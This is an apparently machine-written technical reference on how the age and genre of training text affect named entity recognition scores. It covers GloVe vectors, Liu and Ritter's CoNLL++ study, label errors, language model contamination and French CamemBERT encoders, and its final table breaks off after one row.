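Carlson and colleagues label their scores as averages but give neither the number of runs nor the spread between them. The best available estimate of that spread comes from Liu and Ritter, who trained three GloVe taggers five times each and found standard deviations of 0.49, 0.66 and 2.78 points on CoNLL++. If the two steadier taggers are typical, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 0.7 to 0.9 points, and a gap has to reach 1.4 to 1.9 points to be significant. On CoNLL++, only the gap between the old and new Wikipedia/Gigaword vectors at 50 dimensions is that large.

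More runs would not necessarily favor the newer vectors. If each score is an average of five runs, the threshold drops to between 0.6 and 0.8 points. Dolma's lead of 0.89 points over the 2014 vectors of the same length would then exceed it, but so would the older vectors' lead of 0.87 points at 100 dimensions.

The choice of test articles adds noise that more runs can't remove. If we treat F1 as the share of names a tagger gets right, and the two scores as independent, the standard error of the gap between them is about 0.8 points on CoNLL++, 0.4 on Worldwide and 2.1 on WNUT17. Dolma's 2.8-point lead over the 2014 vectors on WNUT17 is about 30 names, or only 1.3 standard errors. Comparing the taggers' answers name by name would reduce this noise, perhaps enough to make the lead significant, but the published results include only totals.

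The newer Wikipedia/Gigaword vectors have their strongest result on Worldwide, the largest of the four tests. They beat the 2014 vectors at all four lengths, by an average of 1.1 points. If the two sets were equally good, the newer vectors would win all four comparisons one time in sixteen. But the 2014 vectors' score falls from 85.29 to 84.41 when their length doubles from 100 to 200 dimensions, although longer vectors usually do better. If a score can drop by 0.9 points for no apparent reason, the newer vectors' leads of 0.26 and 0.36 at 100 and 300 dimensions are weak evidence.

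### How a missing word becomes a wrong tag

Carlson and colleagues illustrate the advantage of the newer vectors with three words. The first is "COVID-19" in a CoNLL++ sentence about infections in the United States. The correct label is MISC, the category for names that are not people, places or organisations. The tagger with the 2014 vectors left the word untagged, while the one with the 2024 vectors labelled it correctly. Taggers commonly give all words outside the vocabulary the same vector, so only the surrounding words can help identify them. An ordinary word such as "new" would fit before "infections" just as well as a name.

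A word can also have a vector and still be poorly represented, as with "Bolsonaro". Jair Bolsonaro was a member of Brazil's Congress in 2014 but became president only in 2019, so older text mentions him much less. In a Worldwide sentence about a court investigation into him, the tagger labelled his name as a place when it used the 2014 vectors, and correctly as a person when it used the 2024 vectors.

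The third word is "finna", a contraction of "fixing to" that means "about to". It appears in a WNUT17 post that begins "Man Finna bring me". The tagger with the older vectors labelled it as a person, perhaps because a name could also come before "bring". The word was in use long before 2014, so this error has more to do with informal language being rare in encyclopedias and newswire than with the age of the text.

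Shan and colleagues isolated the effect of the word itself in one case. A tagger trained on CoNLL-2003 labelled "Garma", an Indigenous Australian festival, as a place in a sentence about the prime minister's attendance "at Garma". When they replaced "Garma" with "Thanksgiving" and changed nothing else, the tagger labelled it correctly, so the same context led to an error with the unfamiliar word but not with the familiar one.

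The totals do not show that such corrections are typical. Carlson and colleagues say that the newer vectors leave fewer newly prominent names untagged on CoNLL++. Across all names, though, their label counts for the 300-dimensional Wikipedia/Gigaword vectors show that the 2024 version left 44 more words untagged than the 2014 version and labeled 12 fewer correctly. New names may have fared better than the rest, but checking this would require separate counts for them.

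On Worldwide, the tagger labelled one more word from people's names as a place with the newer vectors than with the older ones. Carlson and colleagues, however, say that the newer vectors make this mistake less likely for non-Western people there, as in the Bolsonaro example. The whole improvement came from MISC, which in Worldwide includes nationalities, currencies, events and products. The tagger correctly labelled 138 more MISC words but 75 fewer words from the names of people, places and organisations. It also used the MISC label 287 more times, so about half of the additional MISC labels were wrong.

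The "finna" example isn't representative either. With the newer vectors, the tagger mistook 58 fewer ordinary words in WNUT17 for names. Nearly all of that drop was in words mislabelled as titles of creative works, but the number mislabelled as people rose by eight.

### Date, genre and region

The Dolma vectors are the best evidence that newer training text helps, but their text also differs in genre from that of the 2014 Wikipedia/Gigaword vectors and is far larger. A comparison with vectors trained on older web text would help to separate these effects. Pennington and colleagues released two such sets in 2014, trained on 42 billion and 840 billion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Carlson and colleagues compared the larger set's vocabulary with Dolma's but did not use either set in a tagger. If the 2014 web vectors scored as well as the Dolma vectors on the newer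 tests, the date of the text would explain little of Dolma's lead.

Genre matters most for WNUT17, because Reddit is a major source of both the Dolma text and the test. The test posts date from 2017, so they can contain only about three years of new vocabulary after 2014. Many of their new names are also made of old words. Derczynski and colleagues mention the film title "Rogue One", and both of its words have vectors in any large vocabulary. The 2014 release also includes vectors trained on 27 billion tokens of Twitter text, which would have been an obvious comparison for this test.

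Dolma's lead on WNUT17 is probably not due to test comments in its training text. According to *Dolma* (2024), the collection excludes Reddit comments shorter than 500 characters, and the WNUT17 comments have at most 400. Overlap is harder to rule out for CoNLL++, because its articles were on the web in December 2020 and Dolma includes web pages collected up to 2023. Liu and Ritter guarded against overlap by admitting only models with older training text, a condition the 2024 vectors do not meet. Any effect should be small, since GloVe training uses no name labels and a few articles hardly change the word counts in such a large collection.

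On Worldwide, region affects scores more than date does. Shan and colleagues trained a tagger based on the encoder RoBERTa on CoNLL-2003, and it scored 83.29 on Worldwide. Adding the news from 2020 to its training text raised the score to 84.57, while adding Worldwide's own training articles raised it to 90.10. The second addition was about ten times as large, so they also compared regions using additions closer in size. On the Asian articles, the tagger trained on CoNLL-2003 alone scored 85.19. Adding about 318,000 tokens from the four other regions raised this to 88.51, but adding only 148,000 tokens from Asia raised it to 90.36. All of these additions came from the same project and followed the same labelling rules, so region is the most likely reason for the difference.

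These results are about the text used to train the tagger, not the vectors, but they are relevant to the GloVe comparison. A 2024 copy of Wikipedia is larger, so it may cover more people and places outside the United States and Europe, including many that were already well known in 2014. Scores on Worldwide can't be used to separate the effect of this broader coverage from the effect of information about recent events.

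A character model is another way to handle unfamiliar names. Shan and colleagues combined one with word2vec vectors released in 2017, which are seven years older than Dolma's, and trained the tagger on Worldwide. It scored 87.19 on this recent news, higher than with any of the GloVe vectors, including Dolma's at 86.23. The word2vec vectors differ from GloVe in other ways, so the character model may not explain all of the improvement.

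CoNLL-2003 and CoNLL++ allow the cleanest comparison by date, because both consist of Reuters news and the same taggers processed both. At 300 dimensions, the Dolma vectors trail the 2014 vectors by 0.55 points on CoNLL-2003's 1996 news and lead them by 0.89 on CoNLL++'s 2020 news. If web text were just better or worse than newswire for tagging news, the Dolma vectors would lead on both sets or trail on both. The reversal would be expected if the date of the training text matters. Gigaword's news begins in 1994, so the 2014 vectors' training text includes reports from the period of the older test.

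Unlike the Dolma vectors, the 2024 Wikipedia/Gigaword vectors lead the 2014 vectors of the same length on the 1996 news, by 0.12 points, and trail them on the 2020 news, by 0.19, even though their vocabulary includes "covid". Most of their training text is Gigaword's old news, and having a new word in the vocabulary may not be enough to help a tagger. Dolma's swing of 1.44 points between the two tests is uncertain. If each score comes from a single run, the swing is 1.5 to 1.9 standard errors, based on the run-to-run spreads that Liu and Ritter found.

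## CoNLL-2003 and its 2020 counterpart: twenty models on old and new news

With GloVe vectors, newer training text brought only small and uneven gains on the 2020 news in CoNLL++. Liu and Ritter, who built that test, found much larger differences among other representations. They trained more than twenty taggers on the same 1996 articles and scored each on both the 1996 and 2020 tests. Some taggers that score within a point of each other on the 1996 test differ by five or six points on the 2020 test.

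### How closely the two tests match

Nearly all the articles in the CoNLL-2003 test set appeared between 5 and 7 December 1996. Liu and Ritter collected Reuters articles from the same three days of 2020, split them into tokens with the original tokenizer, and drew articles at random until they had about as many tokens as the original (46,587 against 46,435). Nearly half of the new articles have labels from both annotators, and the two sets of labels agree with an F1 of 96.23. They also labeled old test articles mixed in with the new ones, to check that they were following the original labeling style. Their labels on the old articles scored the F1 of 95.46 mentioned earlier, less than a point above the best tagger of the time.

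The new test has 4,007 names, against 5,648 in the old one, mainly because 71 of the 231 old files are tables of sports results, which contain 46% of the old test's names. One of them lists the betting odds for Real Madrid against Barcelona and contains 59 names. Liu and Ritter report that removing these files did not affect their comparison.

The score still depends heavily on the type of article. Rueda, Álvarez Mellado and Lignos (2024), in *CoNLL#*, sorted the old test into 101 sports, 67 economy and 63 world news documents. LUKE, one of the best taggers, scored 94.72 on world news but 75.44 on economic tables. A different mix of articles could therefore make the 2020 test easier or harder for reasons unrelated to time. A model that scores the same on both tests may have lost points to language change and gained them back from easier articles. Comparing two models on the same test avoids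 this problem.

### Gaps between models on old and new news

The table shows ten of the taggers, with F1 averaged over five runs. The last column gives the change as a percentage of the old score, so the first tagger's 20.25% loss is a drop of 18.43 F1 points.

| Model | Training text of the representation | 1996 news | 2020 news | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-CRF with GloVe | Wikipedia to 2014 | 91.00 | 72.57 | −20.25% |
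| BiLSTM-CNN-CRF with GloVe | Wikipedia to 2014 | 90.25 | 84.37 | −6.52% |
| ELMo | News, mostly 2007–2011 | 92.36 | 87.08 | −5.72% |
| Flair | The same news, plus GloVe | 92.46 | 87.31 | −5.57% |
| BERT-base | Books, Wikipedia to 2018 | 91.38 | 87.73 | −3.99% |
| BERT-large | Books, Wikipedia to 2018 | 91.77 | 89.93 | −2.01% |
| T5-large | Web pages, April 2019 | 91.93 | 91.39 | −0.59% |
| RoBERTa-large | Books, web pages, news to 2019 | 92.71 | 93.30 | +0.64% |
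| LUKE | RoBERTa's text, Wikipedia to 2018 | 94.25 | 95.29 | +1.10% |
| RoBERTa-base | Books, web pages, news to 2019 | 92.08 | 93.13 | +1.14% |

The two BiLSTM taggers feed fixed GloVe vectors into a recurrent network, which processes a sentence one word at a time in both directions. ELMo and Flair are also recurrent networks, but they give a word a different vector in each sentence. ELMo is trained to predict neighbouring words, and Flair is trained to predict characters. The other six are Transformers, the type of network behind BERT and most later language models. T5 repeats the sentence with tags around the names, and LUKE extends RoBERTa with vectors for entities.

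Flair scores 0.38 points higher than RoBERTa-base on the 1996 news but 5.82 points lower on the 2020 news. RoBERTa-base's lead over BERT-base, which is about the same size, grows from 0.70 points to 5.40. Anyone choosing between these three models by their CoNLL-2003 scores would have treated them as nearly interchangeable.

The 20% loss for BiLSTM-CRF is weak evidence about GloVe. BiLSTM-CNN-CRF also uses GloVe vectors and loses only 6.5%, and Carlson and colleagues' tagger scored 84.25 on the 2020 news with the 2014 vectors. Liu and Ritter took their GloVe taggers from different code repositories, so most of BiLSTM-CRF's extra loss probably comes from parts of the system other than the vectors.

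The rank changes that Liu and Ritter list for the 21 models add up to +5. They should add up to zero, because every place one model gains in a ranking is a place another loses. The list has Stanza, a tagger built on Flair vectors, falling 8 places and T5-large rising 11. Ranking the models by average F1 moves Stanza only from 12th to 15th and T5-large only from 7th to 6th. The order still changes a great deal, but different models move the most. XLM-RoBERTa-base, a multilingual encoder, rises from 15th to 7th, ELMo falls from 6th to 14th, and Pooled Flair, a variant that also uses a word's earlier contexts, falls from 2nd to 10th.

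Model size matters as well as training text. All four T5 models were trained on the same web pages from April 2019. The smallest, with 60 million parameters, loses 2.90% on the 2020 news, while the largest, with 3 billion, gains 0.67%. BERT and its more compact relative ALBERT follow the same pattern. RoBERTa does not, since its base version already does as well on the new news as on the old. RoBERTa-base also needs few labelled examples. Trained on a tenth of the 1996 data, it scored 88.49 on the 2020 news, higher than Flair trained on all of it.

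The end date of the training text cannot explain why BERT does worse than RoBERTa, because the two models' training texts end within about a year of each other. RoBERTa's training text was much larger and included 63 million news articles from 2016 to 2019, while BERT's consisted of books and Wikipedia. Isolating the effect of date requires training the same network on text from different periods.

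### ELMo with newer training text

Liu and Ritter did this with ELMo. The original was trained on the 1B Benchmark, about a billion words, largely news from 2007 to 2011. They trained a new ELMo by the same procedure on a random billion tokens from RealNews, which contains news from 2016 to 2019. The two networks predict held-out text about equally well, with perplexities of 40.07 for the new one and 39.7 for the original. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words that would make a prediction as uncertain as the network's, so lower is better. The new version is therefore unlikely to be a better language model in general.

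| Representation | 1996 news, original text | 1996 news, newer text | 2020 news, original text | 2020 news, newer text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 92.36 | 92.11 | 87.08 | 90.79 |
| Pooled Flair | 93.15 | 92.98 | 88.82 | 89.73 |
| Flair | 92.46 | 90.91 | 87.31 | 88.46 |

Replacing ELMo's training text raises its score on the 2020 test by 3.71 points but lowers it on the 1996 test by 0.25. With five runs of each version, the standard error from differences between runs is about 0.28 points, so the 2020 gain is 13 standard errors. It is still about 5 standard errors after allowing for the choice of test articles and treating the two scores as independent. The 1996 test distinguishes other pairs of taggers well, but it does not detect this improvement.

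ELMo builds its word vectors from characters, so it has one for every word, including "COVID-19", and missing vocabulary in the strict sense is not the reason. The original ELMo had not been trained on text that showed how people used the newer names. On the old test, the tagger's own training data can fill such gaps. Rueda and colleagues report how many names three taggers found in the 1996 test, with separate counts for names that also occur in the 1996 training articles and names that don't. Together with the overall figures, these counts imply that about 52% of the names in the test also occur in training. A tagger can learn those names from labelled examples, however old its word vectors are.

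The two ELMo collections may differ in more than date. RealNews and the 2020 test articles both come from Common Crawl, so they may share sources and formatting. Liu and Ritter also appear to have trained each ELMo network only once and repeated only the tagger, so the 13 standard errors probably leave out variation between ELMo training runs. A chance difference of nearly 4 points between two networks with the same perplexity would still be surprising.

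The Flair results are weaker. Newer text raised Flair's score on the 2020 news by 1.15 points but lowered it on the 1996 news by 1.55. Liu and Ritter measure the effect by the relative drop in score from the old test to the new one, which shrank from 5.57% to 2.69%. More than half of that apparent improvement comes from Flair doing worse on the old test. With Pooled Flair, as with ELMo, most of the improvement is a real gain on the new test.

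Retraining RoBERTa from scratch would have taken a lot of compute, so Liu and Ritter instead continued training the finished RoBERTa-base on news from a single year, once for each year from 2007 to 2019, with the same amount of text each time. The relative change in score from the old test to the new one had a correlation of 0.55 with the year of the news, which they describe as a clear trend. With 13 points, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be significant, so this one is borderline. Without 2019, it falls to about 0.3. Scores on the 2020 news ranged only from 92.69 to 93.25, and only the 2019 version beat the original RoBERTa-base, which scored 93.13.

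This experiment was very unlikely to show a large effect, because RoBERTa had already learned from news up to 2019, and a few more passes over news from 2007 would not erase that. It tested whether extra text from a single year helps, and for most years it did not. The evidence that the date of the training text matters comes mainly from ELMo, with some support from the two Flair models.

### Did researchers overfit to the old test?

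Another possible reason for lower scores on new news is adaptive overfitting. By 2020, researchers had spent 17 years reporting results on the same 231 test articles from 1996. If they kept the designs that happened to do well on those articles, part of the progress may be specific to those articles. This can happen even if no model has seen the test data.

Liu and Ritter tested for overfitting with a method borrowed from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using the same sources and periods as the originals. Accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 points. Plotting new scores against old ones gave nearly straight lines with slopes of 1.69 and 1.11, so each point gained on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. Later models had had more opportunity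 to overfit, so if overfitting had produced their gains, those gains should have shrunk on the new images and the slope should have been below 1. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were somewhat harder, not because of overfitting.

For the taggers, Liu and Ritter found a slope of 2.729 and concluded that there was no adaptive overfitting. A line through the 21 published averages reproduces that slope, with a standard error of 0.58, but accounts for only 54% of the variation in the new scores. Four weak taggers that score below 80 on the 2020 news make the line steeper. Without them, the slope is 1.8 (standard error 0.55) and is not significantly above 1.

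However, leaving models out because of their scores on the new test is unfair, since that alone flattens the line. Choosing them by type is better. Twelve of the 21 are Transformers trained on general text (a thirteenth, SciBERT, was trained on scientific papers), and the slope for these twelve is 2.15 with a standard error of 0.38. The true uncertainty is larger, because many of the models share training text or design and so are not independent. Even so, the weak taggers are not the only reason the slope is above 1.

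A more serious difficulty is that gains look smaller as scores approach 100%. A model that improves from 70% to 80% and one that improves from 94% to 96% make similar progress in odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) reports that old and new image scores fit a straight line better as log odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], than as plain percentages. For CIFAR-10, using log odds raises the explained variance from 98.1% to 99.8%.

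Suppose, then, that the newer news lowers every model's odds by the same factor, so that no model copes with it better than any other. If p is the average score on the old test and q the average on the new one, the slope in plain percentages is

q(1 − q) / [p(1 − p)].

The 21 models average 0.913 on the old test and 0.870 on the new, so compression predicts a slope of 1.4 if a perfect score is possible. If agreement between annotators sets the limit, at 0.955 and 0.962, each 1 − p becomes 1 − p/0.955 and each 1 − q becomes 1 − q/0.962, and the predicted slope rises to 2.1. The measured slope of 2.73 is only about one standard error above that. For the twelve Transformers, compression predicts 1.1 or 1.4, depending on the limit, and the measured slope is 2.15. Part of this difference therefore probably reflects a real advantage on newer news. Newer training text can't be the only source of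 that advantage, because the T5 models differ only in size and still gain 1.9 points on the new test for each point on the old.

A slope above 1 is also weak evidence against overfitting. Suppose later taggers score 4 points higher on the old test, but 1 of those points is overfitting. If the 3 real points correspond to a gain of 8 on the new test, the slope is 8/4 = 2, even though a quarter of the old gain is spurious. Recht and colleagues could make a stronger case because they kept the period of the images constant, whereas CoNLL++ changes the period of the news. Many of the later models also have more recent training text, and their resulting advantage on 2020 news raises the slope and can hide overfitting.

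Liu and Ritter ran a second check that removes the difference in time period. They pooled all the CoNLL-2003 articles, randomly split them into new training, development and test sets, and retrained 17 of the models. If the models had overfit to the original test articles, their scores should be lower on the new split, but 15 of the 17 scored higher, mostly by 1 to 3%. One of the two exceptions, XLM-RoBERTa-base, had a standard deviation of 9.42 points, so at least one of its runs probably failed.

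This is better evidence than the slope, but the random split also makes the task easier. In the original split, the training articles date from August 1996 and the test articles from December. Mixing them puts reports on the same matches and events into both sets. That helps every model, and the gain could outweigh a small loss from overfitting. Liu and Ritter note that they had the resources for only one such split and that it may have been an easy one.

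Experiments on other tasks suggest that overfitting of this kind is usually small. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on two image tasks and three language tasks. They chose settings such as the learning rate using either separate validation data or the test data itself. Choosing on the test data raised scores, but often by less than other sources of noise, and the ranking hardly changed when every model was tuned this way. Each search covered only 30 settings, far fewer than researchers try over two decades of published work on one dataset. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) offers a reason why even long reuse may do little harm. Successive models make many of the same mistakes, so testing a hundred of them carries much less risk of overfitting than testing a hundred independent models.

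Overfitting also does not explain the ELMo result. Both versions have the same design, so any overfitting in that design would affect them equally, but one scores 3.71 points higher on the 2020 news.

### Wrong labels in the 1996 test

Label errors are a separate reason why good taggers get similar scores on the old test. *Detecting Label Errors in Token Classification Data* (2022) points out that in the test's first sentence, which is about a football tournament, the official labels mark Japan as a place and China as a person. A tagger that recognises China as a country is therefore marked wrong.

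Several groups have corrected such errors. For *CrossWeigh* (2019), five annotators checked the whole test set and changed labels in 186 sentences, or 5.4% of them. The corrected test set still contains the 1996 articles, but it is called CoNLL++, the same name as the separate 2020 test set. In the rest of this reference, CoNLL++ always means the 2020 news. Rueda and colleagues reconciled three earlier corrections and added their own, changing 457 labels and repairing broken sentences, such as one that ended in the middle of "National Basketball Association".

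The correctors do not always agree on the right label. Under the original guidelines, a country's name counts as a place even when it refers to the national team, so Japan and China should both be places. Rücker and Akbik (2023), in *CleanCoNLL*, label both as organisations because the sentence is about the teams. Their revision is the most thorough, as it also covers the training articles and changes 7.0% of all labels and 9.4% of those in the test set.

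Rücker and Akbik then examined 100 apparent errors by a leading tagger on the original labels. In 47 of them, the tagger was right and the label was wrong. On the corrected data, this was true of 6 in 100 apparent errors. They also trained two taggers on each version of the data. The older one used Flair and GloVe vectors, and the newer one used XLM-RoBERTa-large with the surrounding sentences as context.

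| Labels | Flair with GloVe | XLM-RoBERTa-large | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.77 | 93.94 | 1.17 |
| Corrected | 94.21 | 96.98 | 2.77 |

Wrong labels had reduced the newer model's measured lead by more than half. With either set of labels, the gap is much larger than the variation between runs, so the old labels still gave the correct ranking. The corrected labels may slightly favour the newer model, though, because Rücker and Akbik found suspicious labels by looking for disagreements with a tagger of the same design as that model, and the annotators could see the tagger's predictions when they decided.

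Correcting the labels widened the gap between Flair and a large encoder by 1.6 points. In Liu and Ritter's results, testing on 2020 news instead of 1996 news widened the gap between Flair and RoBERTa-large from 0.25 to 5.99 points. The encoders and training set-ups differ, so these figures are only roughly comparable, but for this kind of pair the age of the news seems to hide more of the difference than label errors do.

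Correcting the labels raises the best models' scores but separates them only slightly more. On the corrected labels of Rueda and colleagues, the scores of three leading taggers rose from between 93.64 and 94.44 to between 95.98 and 97.10. Their order stayed the same, and the gap between first and third grew only from 0.80 to 1.12 points. The highest attainable score on these articles is evidently well above the 95.46 that human relabelling reached against the original labels. The remaining errors are concentrated in economic reports, which contain ambiguous abbreviations and obscure names such as "Algoa Day", a ship.

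### Large language models on the 1996 news

The old test distinguishes even less well between current systems. In *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition in the Era of Large Language Models*, Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters to copy out a sentence with brackets around the names. All eight scored between 93.15 and 93.85 on CoNLL-2003, where a tagger from 2021 had reached 93.64. The 0.70-point gap between the best and worst models is about 1.5 standard errors if the scores are treated as independent, and each score comes from a single run. The same models' scores spanned 2.09 points on OntoNotes 5.0, a larger dataset with 18 types of name instead of 4.

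The test can still separate older models from newer ones. A plain BERT tagger scores 91.70, which is 2.15 points, or more than 4 standard errors, below Llama 3.1 8B, the best of the eight. But some answers now counted as errors reflect knowledge that conflicts with the labelling rules. Llama marked "Permian" in a report on gas prices as a place, while the official label is MISC. In 38% of its errors, the model chose the wrong type. Another 25% are names it marked where the official labels have none, such as "Super 12", a rugby competition. The model was arguably right about that one, since the same corpus treats "World Cup" as a name.

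Contamination is another concern with these models. Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Did ChatGPT cheat on your test?*, asked ChatGPT to produce the beginning of the CoNLL-2003 dataset. It reproduced the first training example exactly, with its labels, and could also generate examples from the test set, including one that labels China as a person. Following the guidelines would not produce that label, so the labelled test file must have been in the training data in some form.

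Zhan and colleagues tested their eight models for memorisation in two ways. With five examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, the models scored far lower than after fine-tuning. When the researchers replaced the labels with arbitrary letters, such as B for a person, scores after fine-tuning changed by less than 0.2 points on average. They conclude that the models do not depend on memorised pairs of names and labels. The first result shows that any memory of the test helps little without fine-tuning. The second is less informative, because a model that had memorised the label "person" for China could learn during fine-tuning to replace "person" with B and still give the memorised answer.

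Isolated label errors would allow a more direct check. If a model repeats mistakes like the one about China much more often than a tagger that cannot have seen the test set, it has probably memorised them. Errors that also recur in the training articles would not help, since any tagger can learn them there.

The 2020 news did not have this problem for the models in Liu and Ritter's study, but it does for language models trained since then. The articles date from December 2020 and have been on the web for six years, so a model from 2026 could have been trained on them.

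## French encoders from 2019 to 2025 on older annotated corpora

The ELMo retraining changed little besides the training text. Updates to encoders in everyday use usually change several things at once, which makes their scores harder to interpret. French encoders are a well-documented example, because researchers at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, helped build both the old and new models and scored them on the same corpora.

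### What changed between 2019 and 2024

CamemBERT is a French encoder with RoBERTa's design and 110 million parameters. Martin, Muller and colleagues trained it to restore hidden words in about 32 billion tokens of French web text (*CamemBERT*, 2019). Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues kept the design and the hidden-word objective for its successor, CamemBERTv2 (*CamemBERT 2.0*, 2024), but enlarged the corpus to 275 billion tokens, mostly from web pages, with some from scientific papers, theses and Wikipedia. Their new tokenizer covers emojis and line breaks and splits long numbers. They also doubled the maximum input from 512 to 1,024 tokens. They hid 40% of the tokens instead of 15% and went through the corpus three times, so CamemBERTv2 had to restore roughly five times as many tokens as CamemBERT.

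The stated reason for updating CamemBERT was drift, since its training text predates COVID-19. However, the new corpus includes four releases of OSCAR, the web collection used to train the original CamemBERT, and one of those releases dates from 2019.

### Ties on grammar and reading, gaps on names

GSD (2013) is a corpus of blogs, news, reviews and Wikipedia text with grammatical labels. The tagging score is the share of words given the right part of speech, and the parsing score is the share linked to the right other word with the right relation. FQuAD (2020) has 3,188 evaluation questions about given passages, and its F1 score measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the expected one. XNLI (2018) has 5,010 sentence pairs, and the model classifies whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The general names come from the 2008 version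 of the French Treebank, a news corpus. The medical score is an average over five corpora, and the last test uses a 2024 corpus on radicalisation.

| Test | CamemBERT | CamemBERTv2 | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSD tagging | 98.57 ± 0.07 | 98.60 ± 0.05 | +0.8 |
| GSD parsing | 94.35 ± 0.15 | 94.18 ± 0.12 | −2.0 |
| FQuAD F1 | 80.98 ± 0.48 | 80.39 ± 0.36 | −2.2 |
| XNLI | 81.95 ± 0.51 | 81.75 ± 0.62 | −0.6 |
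| General NER | 89.97 ± 0.50 | 91.99 ± 0.96 | +4.2 |
| Medical NER | 70.96 ± 0.13 | 72.77 ± 0.11 | +4.6 |
| Radicalisation NER | 84.18 ± 1.23 | 87.46 ± 0.62 | +5.3 |

The calculations in the last column assume that each ± figure is the standard deviation of five fine-tuning runs. For medical NER, they use the ± figures for the five separate corpora, which reach 2.1 points and are hard to reconcile with the tiny ones for the averages. These figures don't include variation from the choice of test items or from repeating the pre-training.

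On the first four tests, a corpus more than eight times as large brought no measurable gain. On FQuAD, the older model gives exactly the expected answer to 62.51% of the 3,188 questions, against 61.35% for the newer one. This small lead could be due to chance, since it is only about one standard error if the scores are treated as independent.

The tagging and parsing tests have the least room left for improvement, and Antoun and colleagues suggest that the scores may be near saturation. The tests can still identify a weak encoder. FrALBERT, a compact French model, averages 78.89 in parsing across GSD and three other treebanks, compared with 88.69 for CamemBERT. But the parser also receives static word vectors and character-based vectors, which can make up for some differences between encoders.

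### Does newer text explain the gains on names?

The names in the French Treebank were in the news by 2008 at the latest, and both models' training text postdates them, so names that appeared after 2019 can't explain a 2-point gain on this test. Training on more names from every period could explain it, as Martin and colleagues suggested in 2019. In their results, recognizing names was the only task on which a model trained on 138 gigabytes of web text clearly outperformed one trained on a 4-gigabyte sample.

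The gain is also less certain than the table suggests. *Data-Efficient French Language Modeling with CamemBERTa* (Antoun, Sagot and Seddah, 2023) reports that a second CamemBERT, with the same design and the older text but only 30% of the training, scored 91.04 ± 0.76 at recognizing the same names. This score closes half the gap, and the remaining gap is 1.7 standard errors.

Differences in fine-tuning may explain some of the rest. The 2024 scores for CamemBERT are identical to the 2023 ones, so Antoun and colleagues apparently reused them. In 2023 they had tried learning rates up to 0.00003 for this task, while for the new models they tried 0.00003 to 0.00007. Such details can affect scores, as one version of CamemBERT scored 89.08 in the original paper but 88.19 when the Inria group fine-tuned it again.

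The medical gains range from 2.3 to 3.4 points on three of the corpora but are only 0.5 and 0.15 on the other two. Antoun and colleagues attribute the gains to the scientific and medical articles in the new training text. That fits the average, but the smallest gain is on MEDLINE, a corpus of scientific article titles. Subject matter probably matters more than date, since CamemBERT-bio, the older model further trained on biomedical text, scores 73.96 and beats CamemBERTv2.

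Radicalisation NER is the only test here whose annotations were made after 2020, and it shows the largest gain. CamemBERTv2, trained on newer text, scores 87.46 on it, but CamemBERTa, which has a different design and the older training text, scores nearly the same, at 87.37. Newer text is therefore not necessary to reach that score.

### A different design on old and new text

CamemBERTa follows DeBERTaV3, an encoder design that represents each token by two vectors, one for its content and one for its position relative to other tokens. It also has a different training objective, in which a helper network replaces some tokens with plausible alternatives and the main network predicts whether each token is original. This provides many more training signals per sentence than restoring only hidden tokens. CamemBERTav2 uses the same design and is trained in a single pass through the 275 billion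 newer tokens.

Together, the four models cover both designs on both corpora:

| Test | RoBERTa design, older text (CamemBERT) | DeBERTaV3 design, older text (CamemBERTa) | RoBERTa design, newer text (CamemBERTv2) | DeBERTaV3 design, newer text (CamemBERTav2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSD parsing | 94.35 | 94.38 | 94.18 | 94.35 |
| FQuAD F1 | 80.98 | 81.15 | 80.39 | 83.04 |
| XNLI | 81.95 | 82.00 | 81.75 | 84.82 |
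| General NER | 89.97 | 90.33 | 91.99 | 93.40 |
| Medical NER | 70.96 | 71.86 | 72.77 | 73.98 |
| Radicalisation NER | 84.18 | 87.37 | 87.46 | 89.53 |

On XNLI, neither the new design nor the new training text helps by itself, but together they add almost 3 points. The pattern is the same on FQuAD, where the gain is 2 points. A better model of the same size could therefore still score higher on both old tests, so a ceiling effect does not explain a tie between CamemBERT and CamemBERTv2.

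Unequal training makes it hard to say why the changes work only in combination. CamemBERTa was trained on 133 billion tokens, less than a third of CamemBERT's 419 billion and about half of CamemBERTav2's total. When Antoun and colleagues trained the RoBERTa design with the same text, tokenizer and number of examples as CamemBERTa, it scored 6 points lower on FQuAD (75.14) and 2 points lower on XNLI (79.89), but still tied on GSD. CamemBERT's longer training therefore hides the new design's advantage on the older text, at least for FQuAD and XNLI.

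CamemBERTv2 may also have been held back by the share of tokens hidden during its training, which rose from 15% to 40%. In *UltraBERT*, Park, Lee and Kang (2026) trained English encoders with different shares of hidden tokens, each until further training no longer helped. They tested them on GLUE, a 2018 collection of English tasks such as judging sentiment or whether one sentence implies another. The average score of the 150-million-parameter encoders fell from 88.9 with 15% hidden to 88.3 with 30% and 87.5 with 50%. If French encoders behave the same way, the change from 15% to 40% lowered CamemBERTv2's scores on tasks like XNLI by about a point. Better training text could have offset that loss, leaving the scores unchanged.

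### Three designs on identical text

ModernBERT, the English encoder from 2024, had beaten DeBERTaV3 on several tests, but its developers did not disclose their training data. To compare the designs fairly, Antoun, Sagot and Seddah, in *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?* (2025), trained a French ModernBERT with the same corpus and tokenizer as the two 2024 models. They trained a second on a corpus with more than three times as many unique tokens, about a trillion, which they built by removing duplicates and keeping documents that a classifier rated as high-quality. Both ModernBERTs trained on a trillion tokens in total, so the first went through its corpus three or four times and the second about once.

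| Model | Text | General NER | FQuAD F1 | FQuAD exact match | XNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CamemBERTv2 | 2024 corpus | 91.99 ± 0.96 | 80.39 ± 0.36 | 61.35 ± 0.39 | 81.75 ± 0.62 |
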